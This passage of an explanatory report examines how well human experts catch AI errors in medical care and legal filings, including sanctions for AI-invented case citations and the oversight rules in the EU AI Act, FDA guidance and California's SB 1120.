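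In the chats, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated how the plans would have scored if each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own. These merged plans scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's contributions to the chats. The generalists could therefore improve on a strong model's recommendations by adding to them, even though their own plans were worse than the model's.

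This result suggests that a doctor who starts with the AI's treatment plan, adds what is missing and removes an item only for a definite reason will lose few of the plan's good recommendations. However, the merged score is only a calculation, and the scoring probably overrates long plans because it ignores cost and any harmful recommendation that isn't on the benchmark's list. Nobody has shown that patients would be better off receiving every recommendation from both the doctor and the AI.

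AI help also reduced omissions in a trial with real patients' test results. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with the help of AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which:

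| | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant errors | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Important content missing | 37.4% | 17.8% |
| Preferred overall | 32.7% | 46.7% |

The specialists considered the remaining pairs equal.

The trial did not score AMIE alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved on the system. In their comments, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, a figure that covers only the ones they noticed. In another case, AMIE, which did not have the test dates, compared two measurements of how much blood a patient's heart pumped with each beat and concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the records and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

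### Editing answers from better models

HealthBench gives some direct evidence on whether expert review still helps as models improve. OpenAI had physicians write responses, some with a model's responses to work from. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians, and according to DAIR.AI's summary of the test, physicians could not improve the newer models' answers.

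The formula predicts this result when *a* rises and the reviewers stay the same. Because the scores are averages, the physicians may have improved some answers and made others worse by about the same amount. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer patients the way a chatbot does. An edit that a patient would welcome, such as cutting a long answer to the two points that matter, could score lower on a rubric that rewards completeness.

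### Reviewing only some outputs

An expert who would lower a system's accuracy by reviewing every output may still raise it by reviewing only the doubtful ones. Suppose the reviewer from the first table works with a system that is right on 95% of its 1,000 outputs. The system can identify 200 outputs as less certain, and it is right on 79% of those and 99% of the rest.

| | Right outputs out of 1,000 |
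|---|---|
| No review | 950 |
| Review of all 1,000 | about 928 |
| Review of the 200 uncertain outputs | about 963 |

The benefit depends on how well the system identifies which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. If it picked the 200 at random, review would lower the total to about 946. Even with good selection, eight wrong outputs in the example go out unreviewed.

Breast screening provides the best test of a similar idea. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

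*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

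At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. It supports giving low-risk mammograms one reader instead of two, but not giving them none. When tested on cancers found by Norwegian screening, the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of them. About one in eight would have had only one reader, which suggests why that reader matters. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. The Swedish trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's findings.

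A sorting rule needs checking too, because it can stop working when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system with mammograms from the British National Health Service. In a simulation on past cases, using the system in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The researchers also ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to adjust the cut-off score.

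### What these scores leave out

Many doctors would object that the trials leave out the most important parts of their work. In a written case, someone has already taken the patient's history, examined the patient and decided which findings to include. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not test these skills, and that written cases may favour LLMs, which often train on similar texts. When a model scores 87% on a case that a doctor has written up, the score depends partly on that doctor's work. The cardiology trial used real test results but also left out the history and the physical examination.

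Doctors may be right to reject some of the advice they get from AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations alone and 70.0% after reviewing an AI system's advice, with very few harmful changes. They still left out many of its suggestions. The researchers point out that doctors have limited time with a patient, spread tests over several visits and try not to waste referrals, whereas an LLM can list every textbook test without facing these limits. A rubric that ignores them can count a doctor's sensible decision as a mistake.

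This objection is strong when the reviewer is the doctor treating the patient, but much weaker when the reviewer is a specialist who has only the record the AI was given. It also doesn't explain the pathology results, because the lung pathologists who kept 324 wrong diagnoses weren't sparing the patient a needless test or drawing on a bedside conversation.

Accountability is harder to weigh. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision and hold the doctor responsible for it, which may be a good reason to require review even where it doesn't improve accuracy. But accountability also makes review time-consuming. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small pilot, three physicians reviewed AI drafts of reports on 24 patients with chronic diseases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing and changed only about 8% of the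 content, but did not report saving significant time. Because they were responsible for the reports, they still had to check everything.

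## How lawyers check AI-drafted work, and why false citations still reach courts

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every line of it, as those three physicians were for their reports. Lawyers have the advantage that anyone with a good legal database can look up most of what a filing states about the law. False citations keep reaching judges, even though this should make them among the easiest AI errors to catch.

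### Six checks

Filings support their arguments with authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted passage has six questions to answer, in rough order of difficulty:

1. Does the authority exist? The lawyer looks up the citation and compares the name as well as the number, because an invented case can carry a real case's number.
2. Is the quotation real? The exact words should appear in the decision, on the page cited.
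3. Does the authority support the point? The lawyer has to read it, since a sentence may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument that it went on to reject.
4. Is it still good law? A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether one of them has overruled it.
5. Does it bind this court? A trial court must follow the courts above it, but decisions from elsewhere can only persuade it.
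6. Is anything missing? The lawyer has to research the question afresh and compare the results with the draft.

Two citations from recent cases show how differently these checks can turn out. The first appears in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. The city's lawyers had cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971), which an AI research tool had invented. The second appears in a July order in *Leiske v. Kidd* from Delaware's Court of Chancery (Will, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that company directors and others in positions of trust nearly always have a financial stake in the business they serve.

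| Check | *Miller* (invented) | *Perconti* (real but misused) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | No | Yes |
| Is the quotation real? | There is no text to quote | The brief's first version put false statements of law in quotation marks, and its second version removed the marks |
| Does it support the point? | No | No, it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit |
| Is it still good law? | It never was | A citator would show this, but a clean result would not help |
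| Does it bind this court? | It appears to, as a decision of Mississippi's highest court | It can persuade, as an earlier decision of the same trial court |
| Is anything missing? | A real authority for the point | A real authority for the point, and any decisions against it |

*Miller* looks impressive to a hurried reader because "(Miss. 1971)" means a decision of Mississippi's supreme court, but a minute's search would show that the citation is false. A search does find *Perconti*, so only someone who reads the decision will discover that it doesn't contain the principle it is cited for.

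The lawyers who cited *Perconti* had a second chance to find this out when their opponents pointed out the false citations and quotations on January 27, 2026. The next day, the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected brief that dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A day later, their counsel, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. He had dealt with the first two checks but skipped the third. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

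### The duty to check

In US federal courts, the main duty to check filings comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing's legal claims. Courts judge whether the inquiry was reasonable at the time of signing, so good faith alone is no defence. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. In *Leiske*, where counsel had blamed a paralegal's review, Vice Chancellor Will held that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

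The American Bar Association gave more general guidance in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It advises lawyers to understand the capabilities and limits of their AI tools, and to match their checking to the tool and the task. A lawyer can therefore check less when asking an AI system for ideas about how to question a witness than when asking it for case law to put before a judge.

In June 2025, the English High Court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources before they use it, whether they consulted the AI themselves or relied on someone who did. In one of the two cases before the court, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it.

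Some courts now require more than a signature. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new Florida rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording clearly covers invented cases and false quotations, and it might cover a case like *Perconti*, but it doesn't mention overruled or missing decisions.

### How checking failed in Mississippi

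*Withers* was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi. Each side's lead lawyer was from another state, and so needed the court's permission to appear and a local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who shares responsibility for the case. In late 2025, the court couldn't find six of the cases cited in three filings, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by the plaintiff's.

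The city's lead lawyer had used an AI research tool. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output, and most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. The court found that she also knew the tool was not designed for Mississippi law. At the hearing, she stressed that she had stated the law correctly even though the cases were fake, but the court gave her no credit for that.

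The plaintiff's lead lawyer had drafted her filing with an AI program. She told the court that she hadn't known such programs could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after she apologised at the hearing, she filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

Neither local counsel knew that AI had been used. One had discussed the substance of the drafts with her co-counsel but had not looked up the citations. The other had let his co-counsel add his signature to filings he had not read. Nobody had checked the filings, although each had two signatures.

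All four lawyers first learned from the court that their filings cited invented cases. Apparently neither side had challenged the other's false citations, though an opponent should be another safeguard.

The court fined the lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from new cases in the district for two years. It fined the local counsel $1,000 each and removed them from the case. The clients lost their trial date and all their lawyers, and had 60 days to find new counsel.

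### A brief that arrived at the last minute

Local counsel in a Delaware federal case had less opportunity to check. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, he told the court he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

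The judge's leniency is understandable, but the arrangement made a proper check almost impossible. Confirming that 40 authorities exist takes 80 minutes at two minutes each, and reading them takes far longer. A local lawyer who gets the brief an hour before the deadline can refuse to sign, ask for more time or trust a colleague. Lawyers probably keep choosing to trust the colleague because it is easiest and usually does no harm.

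Courts disagree on how much to blame a lawyer who only signed the filing. In March 2026, a judge in Oregon ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026). In another Delaware federal case, Choe-Groves (2026) warned but did not sanction a lawyer who had failed to review his own AI draft, because of the circumstances and because he appreciated how serious the failure was.

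### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 cases in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. It had roughly tripled in under ten months, growing by about five cases a day.

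These figures don't measure how often lawyers file false citations or how often AI tools produce them, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin says, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database covers legal decisions, not every fake citation or use of AI in court filings. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them, and errors in contracts and private advice that never reached a court.

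The growth is also hard to interpret because lawyers may be using AI more, judges may be checking more closely, or more people may be reporting cases to Charlotin. Trackers also differ in what they include. The 100 cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) include both suspected and confirmed ones.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves, not lawyers. These litigants often have no subscription to a commercial legal database, so even the simple checks can be hard for them.

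### How often legal AI tools make mistakes

Experiments give a better idea of error rates. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations that resulted. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its number, so a citation like *Perconti* would have passed.

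Even a low error rate per citation can put false citations in many documents. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing a false one at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real percentages lower. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less well-known ones, which take longer to verify.

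Legal research products that use RAG ought to do better, but *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of them, found hallucination rates of 17–33%, according to UNC Law Library. The products date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem persists. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations from what the ruling called one of the "most premier" legal research tools, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

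Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested more recent RAG systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026). They built eight systems, none of them sold commercially, by combining two search methods with four LLMs, and asked them 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

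These errors can be tedious to find. The best system, which used GPT-5, averaged 18 claims per answer about data protection. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but they were spread over 20% of its answers, so a spot-check of two or three claims would usually miss them.

The percentages count unsupported claims, which can still be true if the model drew on correct information that the documents didn't contain. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This rate should be lower, but for the best system's answers about the civil code it was 16.6%, compared with 8.3% for all unsupported claims. The two rates probably come from comparisons with different texts. If so, the 8% at the bottom of the range may be too low.

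A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, many of which rested on a false assumption. The original set included a question of this type, about how data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. On the expert's false-assumption questions, the system that had previously done best made an unsupported claim about 31% of the time for data protection and 32% for the civil code. Checking each source may not reveal this kind of mistake, because the error is in the question and the lawyer who asked it may share the false assumption.

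### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could do some of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They changed case names and numbers, page references, words in quotations, and descriptions of what a court had decided. They also collected 300 statements by LLMs, mostly false, about what real cases had held. They tested the systems on 390 of these 1,300 items and let them search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions.

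| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Suppose a law clerk is checking briefs for a judge, and the briefs contain 100 such errors. GPT-5 would miss about 16 of them and raise about 120 false alarms. Claude Code would miss about 37 but raise only about 20 false alarms. F1 favours Claude Code because it treats precision and recall as equally important. A clerk might give recall more weight, since dismissing a false alarm may take a few minutes, while a missed error could end up in a judgment.

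The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because real briefs contain far fewer errors than the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations were faulty. In a brief with 50 citations and one error, GPT-5 would raise about 20 false alarms and Claude Code about three, if they flagged sound citations as often as in the test. These estimates are rough, because some of the false alarms in the test may have concerned other parts of faulty citations. But a clerk who has already dismissed many false alarms may not look closely at the flag that marks the real error.

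Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find by number. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Wrong page references were the hardest errors to detect. GPT-5 found only 53% of them, partly because many page numbers appear only in commercial databases. It found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed decisions.

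The software also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which people had already checked. But none of the inserted errors concerned whether a decision was still good law, whether it bound the court or whether the brief had left something out. A lawyer who gets a clean report from such a tool therefore still has to do those three of the six checks.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

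Software may also help with the last and hardest check, at least for depositions, which are records of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial and can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, January 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers compare or correct AI summaries of depositions.

An LLM first lists the key facts in the transcript, with the page and line where the witness stated each one. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click on a missing fact, read the testimony and decide whether to add it. The prototype also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation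 as insufficient.

This is the same idea as the "must-have" lists that helped medical experts agree on omissions, except that an LLM writes the list. If the LLM overlooks an awkward admission in the transcript, the lawyer will still see every item ticked and may feel safer than before. Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on nine transcripts but did not test it with lawyers, so nobody knows whether it helps them find more omissions.

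Lawyers who work outside the courts seem wary of using AI to check facts. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who handle matters such as company deals and compliance. The lawyers used AI to draft and polish text, but made limited use of it to verify facts because they worried about accuracy, confidentiality and liability. Their hardest checks often involve several documents at once. For example, existing software can spot a missing warranty clause, but it can't detect when one agreement's account of who owns a company conflicts with the shareholder information in another.

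### What AI did to law students' work

Even when the citations are sound, AI can make legal analysis better or worse. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and various co-authors have studied this in a series of experiments with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

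Newer tools helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues assigned students to work without AI or with one of two tools from 2024: the reasoning model o1-preview or Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool. The trial had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Vincent AI did this without adding hallucinations.

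In April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz reported a trial that asked whether AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. It had about 100 second- and third-year students, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four tasks:

1. Summarise a legal rule from five sources in up to 75 minutes. Half of the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and half had no AI.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, with no AI and no notes.
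3. Apply the rule to a client's problem in up to 60 minutes, with no AI but with the summary from the first task.
4. Revise that work in 20 minutes, with everyone using Gemini.

Students who used AI for the summary did 50–70% better on it and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They also did better when they applied the rule without AI. The researchers had expected early use of AI to harm the students' understanding, but found no sign that it did. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz said that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework.

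That explanation is plausible, but the study's design allows a simpler one. Students could consult their earlier summaries when they applied the rule, and those who had used AI had better summaries, so they may have reasoned no better than the others. The multiple-choice test, which allowed no notes, is a better measure of understanding. Its results give some assurance that using AI for a couple of hours did no harm, but not that using it over years of practice would do none.

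The revision task is closer to what many lawyers do with AI. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. The researchers see this decline as AI replacing careful thought. It also resembles doctors giving up right answers after seeing an AI system's wrong ones, because a bad suggestion can do more damage to a good draft than to a weak one.

Chance may explain some of the pattern. A draft with an unusually high mark probably owes part of it to luck, and would tend to score lower after being revised and marked again, even without AI. Weak drafts would tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone revised with Gemini, so the trial can't separate this effect from the AI's influence. The 20-minute limit may also have led students to accept changes they would have rejected with more time.

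The participants in these trials were students doing structured tasks in an area of law that was new to them, so the results may not hold for practising lawyers. An experienced lawyer might spot a bad suggestion more easily, but would also be more likely to start with a strong draft that AI could spoil. The medical experiments planted wrong diagnoses and counted how many the reviewers caught, but these trials didn't do the same with false citations. Until someone runs that test with practising lawyers working to a real deadline, nobody can say what share of false citations a lawyer's review stops.

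## When the law requires a human expert to review

Each of the Mississippi filings carried two lawyers' signatures, yet nobody had checked the citations. Laws that require a human expert to approve an AI system's output can fail in the same way. A qualified person may be on record as approving an output even though the review had no real chance of stopping a wrong one. A regulator can easily confirm that a signature exists, but the signature doesn't protect a patient or client unless the review behind it works.

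### What a reviewer needs

To review an AI system's output effectively, an expert needs competence in the subject, access to the basis for the output, enough time, and the authority to overrule it.

Competence matters because a reviewer without it can judge only whether an output sounds right. A general licence may not be enough, since a dermatologist may not know whether a heart patient needs a particular scan. But specialists are scarce, and waiting for one can delay treatment. Even a competent expert can be less accurate than the AI, as the pathologists in the lung trial were.

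Reviewers also need the evidence behind the output, such as the patient's record or the contract. The cardiologist needed the records to find AMIE's mistake about two heart measurements. But evidence can mislead. Physicians who used CORA often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Evidence about the case probably helps more than an explanation of how the software works. For example, a pathologist can check a diagnosis against the slide without knowing anything about the model.

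An employer can cut a reviewer's time without changing any rule. A doctor who has to approve 40 outputs an hour has 90 seconds for each. A minimum reading time would be a crude remedy, because it would slow down easy cases and a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open. The first trial with planted errors also showed that plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good check.

Finally, a reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to stop the output. Formal authority may mean little if a manager questions every rejection and no approvals. Reviewers can also use this power to reject right answers, and the lung pathologists lost far more accuracy that way than by accepting wrong ones. That is a good reason to make reviewers explain why they overrule an output, but they can't correct anything without the power to overrule.

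Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that a review will work, but a review that lacks any of them is unlikely to catch much.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and some medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support."

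The two articles cover competence and authority well and partly cover access to the basis of an output, but neither mentions time. A court might decide that "support" includes time. Until one does, a hospital could give a well-trained doctor far too many cases and still claim to comply.

The articles don't generally require a person to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

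Proving that oversight works will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is "effective". It is easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than to find out whether a doctor remains alert to automation bias. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to present an organisational chart and assume it is sufficient proof.

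These duties do not apply yet. Those for uses such as recruitment were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

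The new regulation did not change the wording of either article, but it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly. It also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check

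American law uses the possibility of expert review as a reason to regulate some software less. Since 2016, software that helps health professionals make decisions has been exempt from the medical device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
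- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption could therefore cover an LLM that reads a patient's notes, but not the systems that read mammograms or pathology slides.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) gives non-binding advice on meeting the last criterion. Developers should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the professional to missing or corrupted patient data. Most of this information describes the software in general, so it would help a doctor decide whether the tool suits their patients more than it would help them spot a single wrong recommendation.

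Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions can't meet the last criterion because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar information. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the rules apply. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency believes urgency makes automation bias worse because people can't properly consider other information.

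Law firms have criticised this part of the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA's evidence on automation bias is thin. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". A bigger gap for anyone who relies on the review is that the FDA considers how urgent the decision is but ignores the doctor's workload. A doctor with 60 routine recommendations to read in an hour may have no more time for each than a colleague in an emergency department.

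The guidance also relaxes the treatment of software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA won't enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the doctor should also be checking whether there is only one appropriate option, and a single recommendation gives them nothing to compare it with.

### California's rule on denials of care

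California's SB 1120 comes closest to requiring an expert's decision in every case. It took effect on January 1, 2025 (Proskauer, *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*), and applies to health plans and insurers that use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny care on medical grounds, a decision reserved for a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2024). That person must also consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances (law's text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024).

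The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | FDA exemption | California SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Required, with training | User must be a health professional | Licensed, and competent in the specific clinical issues |
| Access to the basis | Overseer must be able to interpret the output | Software must enable independent review | Clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances |
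| Time | Not mentioned | Urgent uses excluded, workload ignored | No minimum |
| Authority to overrule | Required | Professional's own judgement must come first | Only a clinician may deny care |

The FDA column describes what the software must make possible, so a product can qualify for the exemption even if the doctors who buy it never look at the basis for its recommendations.

### Signing denials in bulk

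Insurance is the clearest example of how a rule can require an expert's signature without ensuring that the expert reviews the case. Suppose an insurer's software marks 500 claims a day as medically unnecessary, and a doctor approves each denial in ten seconds, which takes 83 minutes in total. Reading each file for five minutes would take almost 42 hours, so the insurer would have to pay at least five doctors, which gives it a strong financial reason to prefer ten-second approvals.

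The doctor in this example has a licence, may know the relevant medicine, and can reject any denial. But nobody can consider a patient's history in ten seconds, so the practice would break California's rule if the history mattered to the decision. Proving a violation would be hard, because the signed form doesn't show how long the review took. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists the requirement for a competent clinician as existing law.

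An insurer could reply that many denials need no clinical judgement. Ten seconds is enough to reject a laboratory's second bill for the same test, but the argument is weak when the denial depends on how ill the patient is. A denial after treatment may still leave the patient to pay the bill, though an insurer might argue that it withholds no care. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) notes that SB 1120 covers reviews after treatment as well as before it.

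Patients' appeals don't make up for weak review. State Senator Josh Becker, the law's main author, said in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Many denials may have been correct or purely administrative, but an insurer that wrongly denied thousands of claims could expect only a few appeals. The newspaper also reports a November 2023 lawsuit that accused UnitedHealthcare of using AI to deny claims.

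### Checking a first batch and then a sample

An organisation could have experts check an AI system's first decisions carefully and then only a sample of the rest, instead of pretending to review everything. But even if doctors check the first 250 repeat prescriptions that a system issues and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 120 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000.

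If doctors then check a random 5% of prescriptions, they will see few of the rarer mistakes. If ten in 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them. The other 95% go out with no expert review. Sampling works better for common faults, or when doctors also check the cases that the system marks as uncertain.

Some current laws may allow experts to review only a sample of AI outputs. The EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk. SB 1120 restricts who may deny or change care, so it seems to let an insurer approve requests automatically and have clinicians check only some approvals. That seems sensible, because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.

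### Doctors who check AI-written notes

Many doctors already use AI in work that these laws barely cover. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital and its medical university. They point out that the EU AI Act doesn't govern a clinician's informal use of a consumer chatbot. Yet 56 of the 126 used AI at least once a week to help write clinical documents. They mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

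These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line. Of these users, 64% had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Users who had seen a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they checked more.

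The figures are people's own estimates at one institution, so the true share of checked outputs could well be lower. But some users may have sensibly skimmed routine text and concentrated on risky passages. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend comparing a draft with the patient's record to catch omissions.

That comparison is harder when the AI writes the note from a conversation. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. The conversations averaged 14 minutes and 2,226 words. NotebookLM got an average of 73 words per conversation wrong or left them out (3.3%), and 19 errors per conversation changed the meaning of a word or phrase. It also attributed an average of 48 words per conversation to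 the wrong speaker, which could make a doctor's question about chest pain read as a patient's complaint.
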